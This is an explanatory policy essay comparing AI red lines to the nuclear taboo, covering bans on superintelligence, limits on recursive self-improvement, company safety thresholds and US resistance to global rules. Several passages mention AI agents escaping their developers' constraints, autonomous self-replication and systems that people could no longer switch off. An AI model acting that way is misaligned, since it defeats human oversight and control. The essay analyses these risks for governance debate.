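Like Schelling, Reif prefers limits that people can grasp without a technical briefing. But a rule that is easy to recite can be hard to apply. An AI system that turns down a loan application harms the applicant, yet people would disagree about whether it had broken the rule "do not cause harm". Players who wrote "none" in Schelling's game agreed on both the word and what counted as a breach. Reif's ban on evading oversight comes closer to such agreement than his ban on harm does. He accepts that ten sentences cannot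 replace technical work and regulation, any more than the commandments replaced centuries of case law. He also notes that AI agents have already broken out of their developers' constraints, so a model can learn a rule in training and still not follow it.

A short rule also depends on people being ashamed to break it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that stigma could work for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. In his account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped create a norm that makes it shameful for governments to consider nuclear weapons outside the treaty's rules. A similar treaty could make it shameful to seek an advantage from the most dangerous kinds of AI.

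McNamara calls this norm against acquiring nuclear weapons "the nuclear taboo", while Tannenwald uses the term for a norm against using them. McNamara's version is in one way the better precedent for AI, because many campaigners want to stop people from building certain systems at all. But its success is harder to attribute to stigma, because inspections of civilian nuclear programmes and the difficulty of making the weapons have also helped limit their spread.

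McNamara concedes much of this. He calls the taboo only one of several safeguards against proliferation and expects stigma to come under serious pressure where AI is easy to copy. He suggests supporting it by licensing developers and tracking the chips they use for training. AI also affects almost every part of society, which makes it hard to agree on which dangers to stigmatise first. He would begin with narrow military questions such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, though when he wrote he thought agreement unlikely even on those. The nuclear treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force, while the Global Call's organisers allowed a little over one year.

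### One ban in place of a list

A list of red lines requires governments to agree on every item. Some campaigners would rather push for a single ban on superintelligence, which they believe would prevent the worst outcomes even if governments agreed on nothing else.

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for governments to ban the development of superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed, including Hinton, Bengio and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser.

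Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September 2026, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Legislators in the United States and Britain were already pursuing a ban through bills, as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that month.

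Miotti had set out his reasoning in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). People decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, and no known technique would keep it under human control. No country therefore has an interest in building one or in letting anyone else build one. Miotti also thinks governments could enforce a ban, because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, and the data centres are large enough to track by satellite. He warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

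If Miotti is right about control, a treaty on superintelligence should be easier to reach than most arms control treaties, because governments would be giving up a danger to themselves rather than weapons they want. The argument depends on whether governments believe the premise. A government that expected to control a superintelligent system would see it as an enormous military advantage and have a strong reason to cheat.

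Miotti answers pessimists by pointing out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. The record on acquisition is worse than the record on use, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The world has survived those failures, but by Miotti's own account it might not survive a single failure of a ban on superintelligence.

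In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, draws a different nuclear comparison. He recalls that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. He writes that today's leading AI scientists have not found the risk from superintelligence to be negligible, and report that they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than people. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then gather other countries behind a global ban.

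This is a strong argument for not running the experiment yet. But unlike the nuclear taboo, it depends on an estimate of risk, which a reliable method of control would change.

A third proposal would restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process that might lead to superintelligence. On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society published the *Statement on RSI 2026*. They asked governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely", arguing that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. They also called for auditors who choose their own tests, a way to shut systems down in a crisis, and an independent authority with power over developers.

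Four days later, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months. According to Jeong Seung-pil (2026), reporting for the Korean site iNews24, the researchers recommended that companies should report how far they have automated their research, that inspectors should work inside the companies, and that there should be a way to cut back or pause work that fails safety standards.

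### What "until" does to a ban

The word "until" makes both the superintelligence statement and the September statement conditional. While such a ban is in force, it can be as strict as any other, and a laboratory could not escape it by promising to cure cancer. But the ban also sets the conditions for ending it. Suppose governments promised not to use nuclear weapons first until scientists agreed that a small strike would not escalate. People who hold the nuclear taboo would reject this promise because it makes the decision to strike first depend on research. The campaigners want the decision to build superintelligence to depend on safety research, which is reasonable for a technology with large benefits, but it means their bans are not absolute.

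It then matters a great deal who decides whether the condition has been met. The superintelligence statement handles this well, since no company could lift the ban by vouching for its own work, but its signatories would still have to decide how broad a "broad" consensus must be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), reads the statement as ruling out superintelligence "under anything like present conditions", and expects that any reasonable version would have little effect on AI development for the next few years.

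According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects to the ban by asking how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If nobody can, the ban either lasts indefinitely or needs an exemption for an official project. Ball thinks such a project, run by governments that already have armies and police, would be the worst way to build it.

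The September statement is looser still, because it asks only for a limit, which would allow some of the restricted activity to continue. The Future of Life Institute signed it, but on the day it came out the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country for a complete halt to recursive self-improvement in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Four days later, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, again asked for a limit in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), this time until researchers had done the work to make recursive self-improvement safe. Miotti's treaty is the closest of these proposals to a categorical prohibition, because he sets no condition for lifting it.

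One advantage of a ban on superintelligence is that even a single such system would breach it, but superintelligence is hard to define. The Future of Life Institute describes it as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and a developer could argue for a long time about what "significantly" and "essentially" mean.

Recursive self-improvement is a weaker candidate for an absolute prohibition, because it is too late to set the limit at "none". According to Jeong, AI wrote less than a tenth of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A rule that AI must not help to build AI would have been simple, but companies were already using AI this way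 before the campaigners wrote their statement.

They therefore ask governments to turn the companies' own limits into a common threshold that outsiders can verify. In 2025 the companies had set different limits for much the same danger, like the losing players in Schelling's game who pick different numbers. One of OpenAI's tests for its critical level was whether a new generation of models arrived in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months. Anthropic's highest level was two years of ordinary progress in a single year. It estimated that ordinary progress increased effective training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, 35-fold each year, so two years' worth would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold.

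Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a breach of either ban. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show how capable the model inside it is. Miotti's plan would therefore control the inputs needed to build AI, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. A nuclear explosion would at least prove a breach, but if Miotti and Browne are right, the equivalent proof for superintelligence would be a system that people could no longer switch off.

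For the same reason, punishment would have to come before the forbidden system existed. Miotti proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against any country that tries to build one. The public would also have to find the attempt itself repugnant, and there are early signs that people are trying to encourage that reaction. In November 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates were among those who signed a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement. Yet the Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also accused the company of boasting to prospective investors that self-improvement was its "competitive advantage", which a company would be unlikely to do if a taboo were in place.

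### Anthropic's refusal

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused, despite serious consequences, to lift its restrictions on using its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

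After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March. President Trump ordered a government-wide ban on the company, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic estimates that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

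In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

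According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They wrote that it was up to the President and the Secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

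A categorical prohibition rules out that balancing, but only one of Anthropic's two limits was clearly meant to be categorical. The company opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that would apply however well the technology worked. It refused autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough, so a more reliable model could change its position.

The government also penalised the company that refused to cross a line, whereas a government that broke the nuclear taboo would itself expect condemnation from others. The refusal shows that a company can keep to a limit on use under heavy pressure. It is weaker evidence that a company can keep to limits on capability, because the same company dropped its promise to pause unsafe development that year.

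Anthropic's limits also applied only to its own products, so the Pentagon could look for another supplier with fewer restrictions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign says more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same two limits.

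## The case for thresholds that trigger safeguards

Anthropic's refusal to lift its two limits on military use was unusual. Most of the large developers' promises about dangerous models set thresholds that trigger safeguards, a delay or a halt. Supporters of this approach think that red lines should work the same way and that governments need not ban any type of AI system outright.

### The condition agreed in Seoul

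In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

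The words "unless adequately mitigated" turn a potential ban into a condition. A company that considers it intolerable for a model to help beginners make nerve gas may still develop and sell a model able to do so if its safeguards work, for example by blocking dangerous answers and checking who gets access. Without those words, the company could not develop such a model at all. The threshold applies to the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore be on different sides of the same threshold, and a model can suddenly cross it if someone finds a way around its filters.

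A nuclear rule written this way would let an army use a warhead as long as it adequately contained the fallout, which is the kind of exception the taboo excludes.

In the Seoul text, the companies did promise that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

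The idea of a conditional halt predates the summit. In 2023, the American standards institute NIST recommended that developers facing catastrophic risks stop "until risks can be sufficiently managed" (quoted in Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*).

### From an acceptable risk to a test

In principle, a company can derive a threshold in four steps. It chooses the highest probability of harm it will accept, models how an AI capability could lead to that harm, calculates how capable a model would have to be to raise the probability above that limit, and tests whether its models are that capable.

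Suppose a company worries that its model could help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. It sets the acceptable probability by borrowing the standard for civil aircraft, which allows a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system about once in a billion flight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the standard would allow a model in continuous use about a 1 in 114,000 chance of causing such an epidemic each year. This reading of the standard is generous, because an airliner might carry only 300 people. A limit that allowed the same expected number of deaths per hour would have to be more than 3,000 times stricter.

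Next, the company estimates how often people attempt such an attack and how likely they are to succeed. For illustration, if ten groups try each year, each must find a workable design, produce the pathogen and release it effectively, and each step has a 1 in 100 chance of success, then each group has a one-in-a-million chance overall. The yearly risk without AI is therefore about 10 in a million. If the model triples the chance of success at the first two steps, the yearly risk rises ninefold to 90 in a million. The model has then added 80 in a million, far more than the 8.76 in a million that the aviation standard allows.

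The capability threshold follows from the same numbers. Adding 8.76 to the original 10 multiplies an attacker's overall chance of success by about 1.88. If the model helps equally with the first two steps, it reaches the threshold when it raises the chance of success at each from 1 per cent to about 1.37 per cent.

The company could still release the more powerful model if its safeguards stopped nine out of ten groups from getting any help. The added risk would then fall from 80 in a million to 8, just inside the limit.

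Testing for such a threshold is difficult. The company could ask one group of novices to attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with the model's help, and another to attempt it without. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.37 per cent, it would need more than 13,000 people in each group. So it would probably have to use an easier task or written questions, and ask experts what the results imply about a real attack.

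*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar method by Murray and colleagues. They estimate the risk without AI from historical data, then ask experts to translate a model's scores on standard tests into its effect on each step of an attack. They also experimented with AI-simulated experts. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of expected damage. When researchers applied the method to hacking, they found that AI increased the risk across different types of attack. In some cases attackers could do more, while in others they could attack more often or needed less skill.

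The paper also explains why such estimates are fragile. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, as the epidemic example did. But a group that can design a pathogen is probably better than average at producing one, so multiplying the separate probabilities understates the risk. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated. The historical baseline is also becoming harder to establish as attackers start to use AI without anyone noticing.

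The choice of acceptable risk can matter even more than these errors. If the company had accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, its model could have multiplied attackers' chances about a hundredfold before reaching the threshold. No experiment can show which number is right, because the choice is about how much danger a company may impose on other people.

Companies have mostly set their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. "Significantly" has no exact cutoff, and neither does "substantially" in the Beijing statement. The calculation could replace such words with numbers, but few of the numbers are reliable enough yet.

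### What a threshold can do that a ban cannot

One advantage of a threshold is that people can correct it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself without human approval, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that replication at the level it had first considered did not justify those safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt further evaluation. Of the Beijing scientists' red lines, the one closest to all-or-nothing prohibited almost the same ability. If Anthropic was right, a ban would have stopped useful models for little gain in safety. A critic could reply that the company relaxed the limit because it was inconvenient.

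Thresholds also allow systems that do much more good than harm. A model that understands viruses well enough to help a weapon maker can also help a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's policy lets the company exempt trusted users from the filters that block dangerous answers, so the researcher can use abilities that the company withholds from the public. A ban on any model that "facilitates" weapons development, as in the Global Call's example, would deny those abilities to the researcher as well.

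Thresholds that trigger safeguards also give developers a reason to invest in safety, because better safeguards might get a model released, which they could not do if a government banned the model regardless of its safeguards. Anthropic counts this pressure, which it calls a "forcing function", among the past successes of its policy.

Finally, legislators can turn thresholds into legal duties. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and European regulation. SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The world leaders who called for limits on AI in September 2026 also spoke of thresholds.

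The European Union has gone furthest towards writing the Seoul condition into regulation. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Under the code, a company defines in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and continues developing or releases a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act also bans certain uses of AI outright, such as social scoring.

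But the code does not set a single acceptable probability. It calls for companies to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that experts do not agree on what those are. Companies still propose their own thresholds, although a regulator can ask them to justify the numbers, which improves on a purely voluntary promise.

### Three companies' limits on self-improvement

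Recursive self-improvement is a hard case for thresholds because it can build up gradually inside the companies that are supposed to detect it. The three best-known frameworks describe the danger similarly but attach different consequences to it.

| Company and version | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Closer monitoring, security research and outside review, with a delay only in certain situations |
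| OpenAI, April 2025 | An AI agent surpasses human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, or could fully automate any Google team working on AI at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case that the company must approve before release |

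Anthropic now illustrates a doubling in the speed of progress with an example in which effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year and would grow 81-fold at twice the speed. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress, which also depends on other things, such as the supply of chips.

Of the three, only OpenAI clearly promises to halt development, but specifying adequate safeguards is easier than having them in place. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry because they would achieve little if other developers ignored them.

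Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models become more powerful than its safety procedures can handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

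Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

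Anthropic's current policy commits it to a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the self-improvement threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks; Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in a close race with a careless rival, when the temptation to continue would be greatest.

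The argument about careless rivals is partly reasonable, because a company that stops alone may not make the world safer. But a promise that depends on rivals is more like a habit of restraint than a taboo, since one company's decision to race can release the others. Such a promise is also in some tension with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The Seoul text does allow companies to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained its change.

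The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies, and called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

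### Moving the threshold

The most serious objection to company thresholds is that companies can change the thresholds they set. Anthropic has kept an unusually detailed public record of its changes, publishing nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Not all of the revisions loosened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

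Anthropic added the self-improvement threshold in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and revised it again in February, April and July 2026. The July revision excluded cases where AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic argued that a level trend might well continue without accelerating, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

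Within weeks, Anthropic was very close to the revised threshold. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

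METR calculated from the private report's figures that the acceleration was 1.97. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly growth, that would mean about 76-fold growth, compared with a threshold of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to mean much. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. But by early November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it had, as she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

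On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Acting on forecasts helps because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in test results. But outsiders must trust the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept confidential.

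Under an absolute ban, Anthropic would have had to stop at that point. Its own policy required a pause only if one of the two special situations applied. On 30 November, the company nevertheless announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

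This is better evidence for thresholds than their critics might have expected. Anthropic reported crossing a line that it had made harder to cross only four months earlier, and accepted some costly restrictions. But it chose those restrictions itself and can lift them when it likes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down slightly.

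The obvious remedy is to take the decision away from the companies, and Anthropic broadly agrees. It suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

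Amodei's proposed law would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. Neither figure stands out as "none" did for Schelling's players. A legislature could choose a figure, as it does for drivers' alcohol limits, but a company in another country would not have to obey it unless that country's government had agreed to the same figure.

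## The case against international AI prohibitions

Amodei's speed limit and Miotti's treaty would both need governments to accept common rules. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, opposes such rules in principle, for reasons that go beyond self-interest. Critics elsewhere share some of those reasons, and even campaigners for red lines accept that there has been at least one false alarm about AI.

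### The lesson of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. The company withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far.

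Segerie thinks a ban on models as capable as GPT-3 would probably have been a mistake. Such a ban would have ruled out ChatGPT. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022.

OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually, watched how people used it, and learned that its fears had been excessive. An absolute ban would have prevented that test, and it would have seemed to work because the feared flood of fake news would never have come. The idea of generating electricity with nuclear explosions was left untested in a similar way.

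The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument, that AI may be a "normal" technology that changes the world about as gradually as earlier ones did. If so, they argue, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse, and governments would do better to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but says this is not the question that matters.

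Advocates of bans answer that people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a ban would certainly prevent a catastrophe if one were coming, and would otherwise only deprive the world of the technology's benefits. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the value of the benefits. The ban is worth having when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as losing the benefits, any probability above 1 in 1,000 justifies the ban.

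Prominent people in AI put the probability far higher. In *We're all going to die?* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky lists estimates of 10 to 25 per cent, and some higher. But Gunitsky warns that these numbers reflect personal confidence and can't be read like lottery odds, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. Anyone who imagined a large enough disaster from GPT-2 in 2019 could also have used the same formula to justify banning it.

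Segerie's partial answer is to reserve red lines for severe international risks. The superintelligence statement adds a way to lift its ban, so a mistaken ban would only delay the benefits, provided someone can show that a system is safe before anyone builds it. Neither answer includes a test that would have cleared GPT-2 in 2019 and would still catch a dangerous system. If the caution of 2019 was reasonable, as Segerie thinks, it was still mistaken, and reasonable people could make the same kind of mistake again.

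These objections apply mainly to bans on AI capabilities, rather than bans on particular uses. If governments forbid AI to launch nuclear weapons and later discover that it would have been perfectly reliable, they will have lost very little.

### A race with a prize

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, addressed the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, two days after the Global Call was released. South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister wanted formal measures to control military AI, but Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance", as Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think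 tank CSIS.

The administration repeated its position through 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argued that rules for AI "must be local" because they should serve the needs of particular people. In June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", Prokerala reported in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

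At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch of the Global Call, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and likened people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries, not including China or the United States, had just asked for binding safety measures. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China. The United States has still joined some narrower agreements.

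Trump's remark about winning is a better argument than his comparison with climate warnings, because it holds even for someone who thinks AI is fairly dangerous. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies believe superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving at a predictable rate, and that its arrival would transform geopolitics. A country that kept its promise not to build such a system might have no defence against a country that broke the same promise.

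An agreement that both sides obeyed would also hurt the leader more than the follower. If American companies are a year ahead and both countries accept today's American level as a ceiling, Chinese companies can reach it in about a year and erase the lead.

The nuclear taboo never required a sacrifice of this kind, since Washington and Moscow kept building warheads as it grew stronger. However, in 1953, when Dulles was complaining about the taboo, the United States had a far larger arsenal than the Soviet Union, so not using the weapons meant giving up much of their advantage. A leading power can therefore accept a limit on use, but there is much less historical reason to expect it to accept a limit on the size of its lead.

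Campaigners such as Miotti reply that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control. They can also point out that China sounds more willing to accept limits than the United States does. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump even with Xi Jinping. Meanwhile, the two governments were holding talks on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

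China's openness is only modest evidence, because a country that is behind has the most to gain from shared limits. The talks are more encouraging, since Washington would probably not take part if it wanted no limits. But a government that believes it is ahead and could control what it builds still has a strong reason to refuse a ban on building. The campaigners' only answer is to persuade that government that it could not keep control.

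### What the nuclear comparison gets wrong

Proposals to govern AI like nuclear technology usually take non-proliferation as their model, and Klyman and Piliero explain why it fits AI poorly. They accept that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, uranium or plutonium for nuclear power and weapons and advanced chips for AI. But a country can generate nuclear electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so governments can permit power stations and forbid the step that leads to a weapon. AI has no such step, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

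AI also spreads more easily than nuclear technology. Intelligence agencies can notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges, but once a developer has published a model, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. Businesses build most AI models. By Klyman and Piliero's count, they produced 51 notable models in 2023, while governments produced two.

AI companies want customers, whereas nuclear weapons never had a consumer market. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release a model. A launch kills people directly, while a released model does harm later, when some users use it maliciously and many others already depend on it for ordinary work.

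Klyman and Piliero add that a better AI model is always worth having. In contrast, a country that could destroy its enemy even after suffering a first strike gained little from another hundred warheads, so it could agree to stop there. Moratto (2026) builds on this contrast in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, an essay distributed by RealClear, to argue that stability will come only from control "of the continuum" and not from a balance of power.

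These are good reasons to doubt that a non-proliferation treaty for AI would work, but they are weaker objections to a comparison with the nuclear taboo. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend restricting states' actions where nobody can restrict what they possess. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and the agreement that stopped American and Soviet warships from manoeuvring dangerously close to one another. The nuclear taboo likewise restricts the use of nuclear weapons rather than their possession.

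The nuclear taboo is absolute even though yields form a continuum, so a continuum of AI capabilities doesn't rule out an absolute limit. Physics made the taboo's boundary easier to draw, however, because no other weapon splits atoms. Nobody has found a comparable feature inside an AI system that would mark the moment it became superintelligent, so governments would have to agree on a line by convention, as they do with borders.

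The profit motive is a smaller obstacle to prohibition than it looks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Global Call's organisers cite as a precedent, covers an industry that profits from chemicals with both peaceful and lethal uses. The treaty bans these chemicals according to the purpose they are meant for, so companies may still make phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, for use in plastics. Governments could likewise ban the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without restricting the general models behind them. They could not ban loss of control this way, because nobody would intend it.

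Some critics object to the images that nuclear language evokes. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-specific rules. Stanford CISAC, a security research centre, suggests in *Today's AI Threat* that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because its effects would spread through the world's systems in complex and uncertain ways. This is a useful correction, though a rule against the first nuclear strike would prevent the winter as well as the war. An absolute ban can deal with diffuse harm if one recognisable act sets it off, but no such act sets off mass unemployment, one of the dangers in the Global Call.

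In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) criticizes the whole vocabulary of AI. Sinha argues that the term "AI" covers many techniques with no common essence, and that words such as "hallucination" and "rogue agency" lead lawmakers to regulate AI as if it had a mind. Loose terms can also widen a ban. Trump announced in his speech that American documents would call all AI "super intelligence", and under that usage a treaty banning superintelligence would ban all AI, including spam filters.

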